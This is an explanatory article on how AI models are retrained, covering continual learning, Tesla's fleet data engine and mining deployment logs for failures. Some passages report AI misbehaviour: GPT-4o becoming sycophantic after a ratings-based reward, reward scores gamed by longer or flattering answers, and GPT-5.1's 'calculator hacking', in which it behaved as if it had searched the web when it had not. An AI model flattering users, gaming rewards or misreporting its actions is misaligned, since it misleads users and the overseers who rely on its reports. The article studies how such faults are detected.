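# Automated post-training pipelines and the shrinking AI retraining cycle

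## How models are updated today and what continual learning would add

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which stop changing once the company releases the model, and everyone who uses that version shares the same ones. To make the next version, the company finds where the current one fails, builds training material from those failures, retrains the model, tests it and releases it. AI systems now do a growing part of that work. If a company could retrain its shared model every day on the previous day's failures, would it matter that the weights stayed frozen in between?

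In a footnote to *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the author imagines the gap between model releases shrinking from fifty days to a day or an hour, with each version passing its written notes to the next. The author thinks that, in the limit, this would be equivalent to a model that learns continually. Whether that is right depends largely on what counts as learning and on what a frozen model can already pick up.

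### Pretraining and post-training

Training begins with pretraining, which adjusts a network's weights to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the web, books and code. Nathan Lambert says in *Lecture 1* of a course on the subject that pretraining usually uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. The resulting model does little besides complete text. When Lambert gives the pretrained version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", it continues with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

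Everything after that is post-training, for which companies use three main methods.

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to answer prompts by imitating examples. Trainers collect prompts with good answers, written by people or by existing models, and adjust the weights to make those answers more probable. Tülu 3, a post-trained version of the same Llama model, responds to the prompt about 2006 with a full sentence naming Bush, gives the dates of both his terms, and stops.

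Preference tuning works from comparisons, because people can often tell which of two answers is better when they could not have written the better one. Take a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One answer says that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones; the other mumbles something about light and the atmosphere and calls it physics. A person, or often now another AI model, picks the clearer one. In the classic method a separate reward model is fitted to many such pairs. It gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*), with

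P(better answer wins) = σ( *r*(*x*, *y*_better) − *r*(*x*, *y*_worse) )

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. The trainers then push the language model towards high-scoring answers and subtract a penalty for moving far from its starting point. They need the penalty because the score only stands in for what people want, and a model can raise it with answers that are merely longer or more flattering.

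Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned score with an automated check. The model attempts a maths problem many times and software compares each final answer with the correct one, or the model writes a program and software runs tests on it. Training makes the successful attempts more likely.

The balance among these methods has changed greatly. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became the template for early chatbots, used roughly 10,000 examples for imitation, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Tülu 3 used about a million in 2024, but only some 10,000 prompts for RLVR. Large-scale reinforcement learning became central to the recipe with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in January 2025. Estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in Lambert's *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026),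 show post-training rising from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%. By these estimates, most computing now goes into a stage that companies can repeat without starting from scratch, which is how they update their models. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each major update to its GPT-4o model involved new post-training, often with many small changes that staff tested separately and then combined.

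### Frozen weights, context and written memory

During training, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. They test some of these and release one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. It illustrates the drawback of freezing the weights with a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot. CodeBot was trained in January, so its weights contain nothing about a software library that came out in March. It also repeats the same mistake on a customer's code even after a hundred corrections.

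A frozen model can still use a correction if someone puts it in the model's context, the text available to the model while it works. This includes instructions, the conversation so far and any files it has opened. According to the essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a context of 128,000 tokens holds about as much as a 300-page book. The essay compares the frozen model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories and can follow a conversation but forms no new memories. The context is lost when the session ends, so AI companies use written memory, which serves the same purpose as a notebook for such a patient. Software stores text outside the model and loads it into later contexts. ChatGPT and Claude keep profiles of their users this way, and a coding agent may read a file of standing advice at the start of every session.

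Keeping such records in a model's context can improve its performance substantially without changing its weights. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) ran a small open model through 109 tasks in four settings, including a code repository and a database, and scored each task before the model could learn from it. With nothing carried over between tasks, the model succeeded 28.8% of the time. Replaying its earlier attempts in the context raised that to 49.4%, and updating the weights as well raised it to 51.6%. The model often skipped checking its work when it had old attempts in its context, and the weight updates partly corrected this. Each run covered only 21 to 44 tasks, though, and a context that fits a few dozen past attempts may not fit a few thousand.

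A model that keeps notes in its context eventually runs out of space. *When Memories Get Good* gives a rough calculation with made-up numbers. A model with a million-token context keeps half of it free for the current task, does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each, so the notes fill the other half in 50 days. A new version may be out by then, and the notes can be moved to it. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that stored experience stayed useful when another model took it over.

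The main technical obstacle to updating a model's weights as people use it is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new material. A network's knowledge is spread across shared weights, so changing them to learn something new can damage what it learned before. Researchers described the effect in 1989, and it still affects large models. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* that training on a handful of recent interactions erodes general abilities, and that retraining after every session would cost far too much.

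Their own experiments show that written memory is also prone to forgetting. In one, a model repeatedly revised its own standing instructions while its weights stayed fixed. It practiced first on requests where it had to ask the user for a missing detail, then on requests where every detail was present and needless questions counted against it. Success on the first kind of request rose by 15.5 percentage points during practice, but fell by 13 points after practice on the second kind.

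Companies have other reasons to release models in fixed versions. A model that learned from every conversation would learn from malicious ones, and *Teaching AI to learn*, an overview from the AI news site Transformer, points out that users could easily train it to be racist. Safety testers also need a fixed model, because their results are little evidence of how the model will behave after its weights change. If a stored document turns out to be harmful, it can be deleted, but nobody knows how to reliably remove something a model has learned from its weights. Serving is also cheap partly because one set of weights can process many users' requests in a batch, which stops working if each user has a different set.

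### What counts as continual learning

People use the term in a wide and a narrow sense. The CLE Team, a group that built a benchmark called *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), writes the wide one as an update rule:

(θ_new, s_new) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ stands for the weights, *s* for whatever the system stores outside them, and *e* for new experience. A model with frozen weights and good notes qualifies as a continual learner in the broad sense, because *s* can change while θ stays fixed. The Oxford paper uses the narrow sense, which counts only changes to the weights. Both senses require learning to persist and accumulate while a system is in use, without a separate training phase, and "continual learning" has that shared meaning from here on.

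Continual learning involves several abilities, and a system can have some without the others. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), from a team based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, compared eight methods on the same sequences of tasks. One method, which rewrites the model's instructions, improved quickly on questions about company finances but lost almost all of that gain when the tasks switched to biology. Another, which trains the weights while keeping the model close to its own previous version, finished at or above its starting score in all three subjects, but methods of this family were slow to replace outdated facts. It is therefore more useful to assess each ability separately than to ask which of the two methods "really" learns continually.

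| Property | What it requires | In an assistant that keeps a firm's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The lesson affects the very next piece of work | A clerk corrects a tax code and the next invoice is right |
| Needs few examples | One case, or a handful, is enough | The clerk does not have to correct it fifty times |
| Persistent | The lesson outlasts the session, and later updates | The code is still right next quarter |
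| Cumulative | New lessons build on old ones and do not displace them | A later rule on foreign invoices works alongside the tax code |
| Private where needed | The lesson can stay with one user or workplace | One client's discount terms never reach another firm |

Context does well on the first two rows and fails the third. Written memory adds persistence and privacy but looks weakest on accumulation. The *Continual Learning Exam* tests accumulation with 120 professional tasks, each with five levels, where later levels draw on experience from earlier ones. The agents' weights stayed frozen, so they could carry lessons forward only in notes and other stored material. After a failure, they received feedback and one more try. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Code running the model Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks. I would not read those figures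 as a pure measure of learning, because an agent that fails level two for lack of ordinary skill never sees level three.

Periodic retraining has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It makes lasting changes to the model's weights, but those changes come late, usually require many examples, and affect every user at once. How much of this would change with daily retraining is still disputed.

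The answer matters for AI risk because some people expect today's models to stay limited because they do not learn on the job as a new employee does. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that this was a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed. Transformer's overview contrasts them with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who suspected the problem was easier than it seems, and Lambert, who thought that scaling up existing systems would produce something indistinguishable from human learning. If fast retraining and good notes together supply most of the missing properties, models could overcome this limit without a theoretical breakthrough, and forecasts that rely on the limit are too slow.

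### The retraining cycle

A company that updates by versions goes round a loop of six stages. It collects records of how people use the model and where they complain. It diagnoses the failures, grouping similar ones together. It builds tasks or examples that exercise the weakness, trains on them, and tests the resulting checkpoint for the fix and for damage elsewhere. Then it rolls the new version out. The cycle time is the sum of the stages less any time saved by running them side by side:

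T = t_collect + t_diagnose + t_build + t_train + t_test + t_rollout − overlap

As an illustration, if the stages took 7, 2, 5, 3, 4 and 1 days, the cycle would take 22 days. If staff saved 5 days by starting diagnosis and task building while records were still coming in, the cycle would take 17 days. Even if training then took no time, the cycle would take 14 days.

Cycle time is different from the interval between releases. The same company could release a new version every week by starting a new cycle each week and running several at once. Each version would still address complaints up to 17 days old, and that delay matters more to the person who complained than how often new versions come out.

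OpenAI says it made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year or so after the model's launch in May 2024, about one every ten weeks. The last began rolling out on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Over the weekend, staff saw that the model had become too eager to please, validating users' doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. One likely cause was a new reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Late on Sunday, staff changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours even though that version needed no new training. At that pace, rollout alone would fill a daily update cycle, but Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has since updated a model as often as every five hours.

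## Tesla's fleet data engine as a precedent

Tesla was retraining a shared model on failures from its customers' cars years before ChatGPT. Its driver-assistance software, sold as Autopilot and in a fuller version as Full Self-Driving (FSD), runs neural networks on cars that also record video. Tesla trains the next version on some of that video. Andrej Karpathy, who led the work from 2017 to 2022, called this loop the data engine. Tesla now uses software developed this way to run taxis with nobody at the wheel, though this took far longer than the company had predicted.

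### How the loop worked

Karpathy explained the method at an investor event in April 2019, which CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day* (2019) summarises. A standard example from that time is a car cutting in from the next lane. A human driver often expects this a second or two ahead, from a blinker or a slight drift, and brakes gently. Software that reacts only once the other car has crossed the line brakes late and hard. The loop deals with the problem in seven steps:

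1. Engineers find the weakness, here the late braking.
2. They write a trigger, a small program that runs on customers' cars and detects one kind of scene. This one fires when a car from a neighbouring lane ends up directly in front.
3. Cars that meet the scene upload short clips of it. A large fleet can return thousands within days.
4. Software labels the clips. Cut-ins need almost no human work, because the end of each clip shows that the other car did move over, and the software can mark the earlier frames accordingly.
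5. Engineers retrain the network on the labelled clips, and it picks up the early cues.
6. The new version runs in shadow mode, which means that it makes predictions on customers' cars without controlling anything. Clips where it was wrong go back into the training set.
7. Once errors are rare enough, Tesla releases the version and it starts to control the car.

Tesla's cars sent back only a small part of what they recorded, so the network's progress depended on which scenes the engineers thought to ask for. This was more selective than Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, suggested in 2019 when he said that "everyone's training the network, all the time", as New Atlas reported.

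### The 2021 figures

The most detailed figures come from a talk that Karpathy gave in June 2021 at CVPR, a computer vision conference, about a system Tesla has since replaced. The company wanted to drop radar from its cars and use a network to estimate the distance and speed of other objects from camera video alone. According to Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21*, engineers had written 221 triggers by hand. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) describes some that fired when two cameras, or a camera and the radar, gave conflicting readings, and others that detected difficult scenes such as tunnel entrances and cars with objects on the roof.

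Seven rounds of shadow mode and retraining produced a million ten-second clips with six billion labelled objects. The clips total only 116 days of continuous driving but average about 6,000 labels each. At one second per label, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 800 years to label every object.

Tesla therefore generated the initial labels automatically, using networks on its servers that were too large and slow to run in a car and could draw on the whole clip. CleanTechnica's *Observations on Tesla's AI Day* (2021) describes a vehicle passing in front of a pedestrian. While the pedestrian is hidden, a network in the car has to guess where they are, but a network on the server can use the frames from before and after. Radar provided a second check, and people then corrected the labels. People had also made the training examples for the labelling networks. Karpathy put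 one such set at more than 100,000 items in posts that Electrek (2021) quoted.

| Step | What software did in 2021 | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a weakness | Compared the new network with the old one, the radar and the driver's behaviour | Decided which mismatches mattered and which scenes to watch for |
| Collecting clips | Ran the triggers on customers' cars | Wrote the triggers |
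| Labelling | Drafted labels | Corrected and verified them |
| Retraining | Adjusted the weights | About 20 engineers trained networks full time |
| Testing | Ran each version silently on the road | Turned wrong predictions into tests for later versions |

Someone at the talk asked whether software could write the triggers too. Karpathy doubted it, saying that general triggers would miss the real errors and that the difficulty of a tunnel entrance is "something semantic that you as a person have to intuit".

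TechTalks reports that the triggers took four months to develop. If the seven rounds ran over the same period, each took about 17 days on average. Customers got a fix made in the first round only after the other six were finished. FSD's main versions have since come nine to eleven months apart. Version 12 reached customers in early 2024, version 13 in December 2024 and version 14 in October 2025. Tesla also releases smaller updates in between, so an improvement that takes three weeks to train may reach drivers soon afterwards or most of a year later.

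### One network from camera to steering

In the 2021 design, networks turned the video into an explicit map of lanes, signs and vehicles, and other software planned a path through it. Tesla has since moved to an end-to-end network, which turns the video directly into steering and acceleration. One reason, according to a talk posted in February 2026 by Ashok Elluswamy, who now leads Tesla's AI team, is that separate rules can conflict (*Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*). For example, rules against entering the oncoming lane and driving through deep puddles don't settle what the car should do when a puddle fills its lane. The right choice depends on whether anything is coming and how far ahead the road is visible.

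The change made labelling less important, because an end-to-end network can learn from the human driver's actions, which the car already records. But the learning problem is harder. Elluswamy estimates that thirty seconds of input comes to about two billion tokens, which the network has to reduce to two numbers. It can easily base those numbers on a coincidence in the video instead of the reason the driver braked.

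The choice of clips therefore matters more. Elluswamy says the fleet can produce 500 years of driving data a day. At that rate, Tesla's customers drive the equivalent of the entire 2021 dataset in about a minute. He says nearly all of this data is dull, and that a lot of work goes into identifying the interesting parts, such as a fire engine crossing the road.

Testing also changed, because shadow mode can't show what would have happened if the network had been driving. The human is driving, so the footage shows only the results of the human's choices. This limitation matters a great deal for a network that steers, though hardly at all for one that estimates the distance to a lorry. Tesla has trained a second network as a simulator. Given the current video and a steering or pedal action, it generates the next frames for all eight cameras, and the driving network responds to those.

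Engineers use the simulator to replay old failures with newer versions of the network. In one case, the car had driven too close to a person walking a dog, and the driver had taken over. In the replay, a newer network steers the car away from the person and the dog. The generated scene was missing a stop sign, which Elluswamy said was not the important detail. He is probably right in this case, but a person had to make that judgment, and a simulator that drops stop signs would be a poor test of whether the car obeys them. Elluswamy considers evaluation the hardest part of the work.

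### The record in 2026

At the 2019 event, Musk predicted driverless Tesla taxis for 2020. Tesla began removing safety monitors, employees who rode along to supervise, from its Austin taxis in January 2026. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that the taxis had covered 380,000 miles without monitors by late July and over a million by 3 September. On 2 December, Tesla announced ten million "autonomous" miles but did not say whether they included supervised ones, as *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) points out. The same article puts the fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles.

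Customers' own cars still need an attentive driver. Fred Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that Tesla promised in October to change that next year.

The safety evidence is mixed and hard to compare. Elluswamy says that cars using FSD go at least twice as far between collisions as manually driven cars, both on highways and elsewhere. That figure is for cars with a person ready to take over, so it doesn't show how safe the software is on its own.

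The taxis without monitors are a better test. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter post by a critic of the company, counts 24 crashes in federal reports over nearly two million driverless miles up to the end of September. Crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, which the post treats as a decline in safety. But mileage grew faster than crashes. Based on Tesla's own figure for July, the distance per crash rose from roughly 40,000 miles before August to roughly 100,000 in August and September. Both estimates are based on few crashes, some of them trivial. The Turkish technology site Webtekno found that in four driverless crashes of the Cybercab, Tesla's new two-seat taxi, the car was moving at about 8 km/h or less. Fatal crashes are too rare to use as a measure here, since there is roughly one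 death per 80 million miles on American roads.

Motorhead also found five crashes in which a remote operator was driving the taxi. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not proceed on its own before the operator took control. A person therefore still handles some of the situations that the network cannot, but now does so remotely.

Regulators have reached few conclusions. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into 58 reports of traffic violations by cars using FSD. Six of these reports involved cars that ran a red light at a junction and hit another vehicle (Xinhua, 2025). In spring 2026, the agency upgraded an older investigation into crashes in fog and other poor visibility to a stage that can lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*). By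 October, it was also reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis speed in school zones (Fred Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*).

Other cases have ended in Tesla's favor. In July, NHTSA closed a four-year inquiry into unexpected braking because it had found little hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The same month, a separate federal agency concluded that a driver in Texas had overridden FSD by pressing the accelerator before a fatal crash, although the driver had told police that the software was on. That finding is a reason for caution about the three further deaths that Hill and Parkinson (2026) describe in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. According to the federal records, one of the systems was engaged, but the records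 are redacted and do not establish the cause.

### Does the precedent favour fast retraining?

Tesla's record gives some support to the idea that retraining a shared model on its failures works. According to Karpathy, the camera-only network in 2021 had fewer false detections and fewer misses than the older combination of cameras and radar. Five years later, software from the same retraining loop drives taxis in several cities without a person on board. Unlike an individual human driver's experience, each improvement reaches every car, including cars whose owners have never met the situation that prompted it.

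It is unclear how much of this came from the loop, because over the same years Tesla also changed the network's design and the computers in its cars, and used far more computing for training. Waymo, Alphabet's taxi company, reached full autonomy first with fewer cars, which is evidence against fleet size as the deciding factor. In IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*, Kilian Weinberger of Cornell University described Tesla's bet in 2021 that a huge amount of video from customers' cars would bring full autonomy sooner than the smaller amounts of data from rivals' few, sensor-laden cars. Waymo had driven more than 200 million autonomous miles by August 2026, and in October it was still covering seven times as many miles a week as Tesla's taxis, according to Fred Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*.

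Karpathy attributes the slow progress to what he calls the march of nines. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, a system that works 99% of the time has two, and each further nine takes about as much work as the one before. He told Patel in October 2025 that Tesla had gone through two or three nines in his five years there. At 17 days a round, that would be 35 to 55 rounds of retraining per nine. The real number is unknown because Tesla did not keep up that pace throughout, but each nine clearly took more than a few good updates.

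Faster rounds might have shortened the march. If each nine simply takes some forty rounds, a company that retrains daily could add one in six weeks, but speed helps much less if each nine depends on collecting enough examples of rare events. If the fleet's 500 years of driving a day happen at an average of 30 miles an hour, it covers about 130 million miles a day. An event that occurs once in 100 million miles then turns up about once a day, and collecting a thousand clips of it takes two years however quickly the company retrains. The red-light crashes present a different problem. Red lights are everywhere, so a trigger for them would return an enormous number of clips in which nothing went wrong.

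Language models differ from cars in the range of their tasks and in how quickly their errors come to light. Driving is one task, and the next few seconds of video usually show what the network should have predicted. Someone who asks a model to draft a contract may not discover a bad clause for years, and the developer may never hear of it. Karpathy similarly told Patel that driving is only one of thousands of things people do and that software engineering has more surface area. He also thought a mistake in important software could be as harmful as a crash.

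Karpathy agreed that "bits are a million times easier" than anything physical. A company can rerun a failed coding task a thousand times in a copy of the same files and check the results with automated tests, whereas Tesla had to build a simulator of the visible world. Patel suggested that language models also benefit from getting basic perception and common sense from pretraining, which self-driving teams spent much of the decade working on. Karpathy was only partly persuaded, because the models still had many gaps.

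The difference that most directly affects cycle time is in identifying failures, a step Karpathy thought software could not take over. In 2021 a person had to realise that tunnels were a problem before any car could look for them, whereas a language model can read the record of a failed session and describe the kind of failure.

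## Finding failures in deployment logs

People were sending ChatGPT 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, according to a figure cited by Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*. No company has the staff to read records on that scale, so software has to pick out the conversations in which the model failed. The work has six steps:

1. Collect conversations and agent runs (records of a model working through a task with tools), within the limits that privacy rules set.
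2. Detect the ones that probably went wrong.
3. Group similar failures into failure clusters.
4. Name each cluster, describing the fault and when it occurs.
5. Confirm on fresh examples that the model really has the fault.
6. Rank the clusters by frequency, severity and how likely retraining is to fix them.

A language model can do much of steps 2 to 5 without hand-written triggers like Tesla's, although it makes mistakes at each of them.

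### Which conversations a company can use

Privacy rules and technical limits remove much of the traffic before the search begins. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 for *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats and conversations from staff, Enterprise customers, the coding agent Codex and the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. They also excluded conversations with attached files, which their software could not yet process.

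The resulting sample represents people typing questions into ChatGPT well, but it represents other uses poorly. If the model misreads spreadsheets, the failure can't be found in this sample, even with ten times as many conversations from the same source. People who opt out may also differ from those who don't, for instance because their work is confidential. A company can fill part of the gap with its own staff's work. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI employees, though these employees aren't typical customers.

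Outside researchers have even less to work with because, as OpenAI acknowledges, AI companies usually cannot share private conversations. Many use WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

### Signs that something went wrong

*Reinforcement Learning Without Verifiable Rewards* (Brown, 2026) points out that production logs show a developer where to look for failures but carry no quality labels. A log records only what someone asked for and what the model did, so the developer has to infer from other signals whether the result was any good.

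| Signal | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rating | Answers that a user disliked enough to say so | Wrong answers that the user liked, and everyone who doesn't rate |
| Repeated request | Instructions the model ignored or misunderstood | Users who give up; it also flags people who simply want another version |
| Undone edit | Changes the user rejected | Faulty changes the user kept |
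| Abandoned task | Some of the users who gave up | Users who carry on with a bad result; it also flags people who left satisfied |
| Failed test | Code that breaks something the tests cover | Everything the tests don't cover |
| AI judge | Faults in any kind of work, including ones the user missed | Errors the judge would make itself, and facts missing from the record |

The first four signals depend on the user noticing a problem and reacting to it, which users usually don't do. Potts and Sudhof had an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.6, assess 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. It found failures in 63% of them. In 79% of the failed conversations the user gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12% the user did, and 9% were mixed.

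In one common type of failure, which Potts and Sudhof call the confidence trap, the model states something false with complete confidence and the user accepts it. That conversation would count as a success under a satisfaction score. Complaints were most characteristic of software development, where people can run the code and see it break. Where users can't check the answer, a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the model is right.

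The 79% figure depends on what counts as a sign of failure. Potts and Sudhof do not count an abrupt exit as one, although a company could track exits. Most of the conversations also contain only one request, so the user had no later chance to complain. Among longer conversations, the invisible share falls to 50%.

The models in WildChat are old, so Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of its single-turn requests to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, but users would still have had little reason to notice most of the failures. Some faults became more common. For example, the judges marked 27.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers as delivering more than the user asked for, compared with 17.2% of the original answers.

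These figures depend on how accurate the judges are. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 independently judged whether each conversation in a sample had failed, and how visibly, and they agreed 86% of the time. Potts and Sudhof then had three models check the conversations for 63 specific signs, such as a user expressing frustration. When both judges were given the resulting list instead of the conversation, agreement rose to 94%. Part of that rise probably comes from giving both judges the same list, and two judges can agree and both be wrong. The judges were also much more capable than the models they assessed, whereas a company checking its best model has no stronger judge to use.

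### Why most flags are false

Even an accurate judge produces mostly false alarms when the failure is rare. Williams and colleagues measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's replies in ChatGPT. The most common, fabricated facts, occurred in 322 of every 100,000 replies, and the rarest occurred in about two.

Suppose that a given failure occurs in 0.05% of 10 million conversations, which makes 5,000 cases. A detector has 95% recall, meaning that it catches 95% of them, and wrongly flags 1% of the conversations without the failure. It catches 4,750 real cases. But 9,995,000 conversations don't contain the failure, and 1% of those is 99,950. In general,

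share of flags that are real = *pr* / ( *pr* + (1 − *p*)*f* )

where *p* is the failure's frequency, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. Here it comes to 4.5%. For one detector to make half its flags real, it would need a false-positive rate of about one in 2,100.

A second check is usually easier to build. For example, another judge might review only the flagged conversations, confirming 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirming 2% of the false ones. The improvement depends heavily on whether the two judges make the same mistakes.

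| | Real cases | False cases | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first detector | 4,750 | 99,950 | 4.5% |
| After a second check with independent errors | 4,275 | 1,999 | 68% |
| After a second check that repeats half of the first detector's false alarms | 4,275 | 50,975 | 7.7% |

A second prompt to the same model may be more like the case in the last row. A better second check gathers different evidence, for example by running the code, looking up the cited source or asking a person.

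False alarms also hide trends. If the failure became twice as common, the first detector's flags would rise only from 104,700 to 109,400, or 4.5%, which staff could mistake for ordinary variation. Missed failures are even harder to study. The 250 failures the detector missed are spread over almost 9.9 million unflagged conversations, about one in 40,000, so someone who read a thousand of those conversations would probably find none. To measure recall, a company can plant known failures in the logs and count how many the detector finds.

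### Grouping and naming

Anthropic published a method for sorting conversations at this scale in 2024. It had built a system called Clio to study how people used Claude without having staff read their chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe four main stages:

1. A language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
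2. Software turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into *k* groups. It assigns each embedding to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats this until the groups settle.
4. A language model reads samples from each group and writes a title and summary. Further rounds arrange the groups into a hierarchy.

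Clio put 94% of 19,476 artificial chats with known topics in the right broad category, compared with 5% for guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81, so the 10 million in the example would cost about $4,900.

Clio's main map was organised by task, which is the wrong arrangement for repairing a model. A model may lie about having used a tool both when planning a holiday and when checking a contract, and sorting by task would scatter these cases across the map. Asking in the first stage what the model did wrong makes them more likely to be grouped together. The number of groups also matters, because too few would merge unrelated faults and too many would split one fault into pieces that each look unimportant.

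Privacy protection makes rare failures harder to find. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, and a model then removes summaries that still contain private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of extracting private information from such summaries, gives 50 chats as an example of the minimum. Williams and colleagues measured extremist content at 4.6 per 100,000 replies. At that rate, a million replies would contain about 46 cases, and Clio would discard a group that small under a 50-chat minimum.

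Some later systems use fixed categories. Potts and Sudhof sort failures into eight types, which makes it easy to compare one month with the next, but a new kind of failure can end up in an old category. Williams and colleagues combine the two approaches by grading replies for known kinds of misbehaviour and running an open-ended audit for kinds not yet on the list.

### Confirming and ranking

A cluster of apparent failures may reflect a judge's mistake or a few odd conversations. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White et al., 2026) describes an AI agent that checks for this by writing new test inputs, or probes, for the deployed model. If the model seems to confuse two categories, the agent writes borderline cases of both. If it seems to fail on long inputs, the agent takes a short input that the model got right and lengthens it until the model fails. Probes that the model gets wrong can then go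 into the training data.

OpenAI also uses its logs to look for failures in models it hasn't released. Williams and colleagues cut off a real conversation after one of the user's messages, have the new model write the next reply, and audit the result. They show that this would have exposed "calculator hacking" before GPT-5.1 came out, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search.

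The replays are better at finding faults than at predicting how common they will be. When a fault's frequency later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. But their estimates of GPT-5.4's rates were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same. For example, they estimated 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. A million replays will also probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations.

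Ranking decides which confirmed faults get fixed first. A simple score is

priority = people affected × harm per person × chance that retraining fixes it

The pipeline should count the people affected by each failure rather than the conversations, because otherwise heavy users dominate. One firm's automated agent could hit the same error 50,000 times overnight, while a different error affects 20,000 people once each.

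The harm weights are a human judgment, and changing them can reverse the order. Suppose 20,000 people get needlessly long answers, with a harm of 1 and an 80% chance of a fix, for a score of 16,000. Another 300 people get a wrong drug dose, with a harm of 100 and a 60% chance of a fix, for a score of 18,000. Setting the harm of a wrong dose at 50 instead lowers its score to 9,000 and puts the long answers first. Brown argues that human experts should get the most consequential questions, such as whether a behaviour is good and whether the goal is the intended one.

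The last factor, fixability, keeps a company from training a model to fix problems caused by something else, such as a badly written prompt, an ambiguous request or an error in the answer key. In one of Atreja and colleagues' tests, a model that picks out names in news text had reported 11,367 names wrongly and missed only 1,890. The agent retrained it on passages without names, but also switched to a larger model and raised the confidence required to report a name from the usual 0.5 to 0.99.

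### Pioneer Agent

Pioneer Agent, from the company Fastino Labs, carries out most of this procedure and then retrains the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs the process and repairs small models with at most about 8 billion weights. Atreja and colleagues describe a production mode in which the agent starts from logs where a person or an automatic judge has already marked each answer right or wrong and supplied a correction. The agent sorts the failures into clusters, labels each cluster as fixable or external, and probes the fixable ones. It then builds a training set from corrected failures, similar-looking cases with different answers and, if the model was fine-tuned before, some of the earlier training data to limit forgetting.

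Each training run starts from the original base model, so staff can undo an update by going back to the previous dataset. The agent accepts a new version only if it fixes enough failures and gets at most two previously correct examples wrong.

In one case study, a model sorted 2,999 customer requests from a public dataset into 30 categories and got 84.9% right. The agent found patterns in the 453 failures. For example, the model had labeled 39 of 40 misclassified flight status questions as questions about the time, apparently because they began with "how long". After retraining, the model got 450 of the 453 right, along with 197 of 198 requests it had handled correctly before. The run took an hour and cost about $3.50. The paper presents this as a rise from 84.9% to 99.3%, but the first figure covers all requests and the second covers only the earlier failures, which also supplied training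 examples. The 99.3% therefore doesn't measure how well the retrained model would do on requests it hadn't seen.

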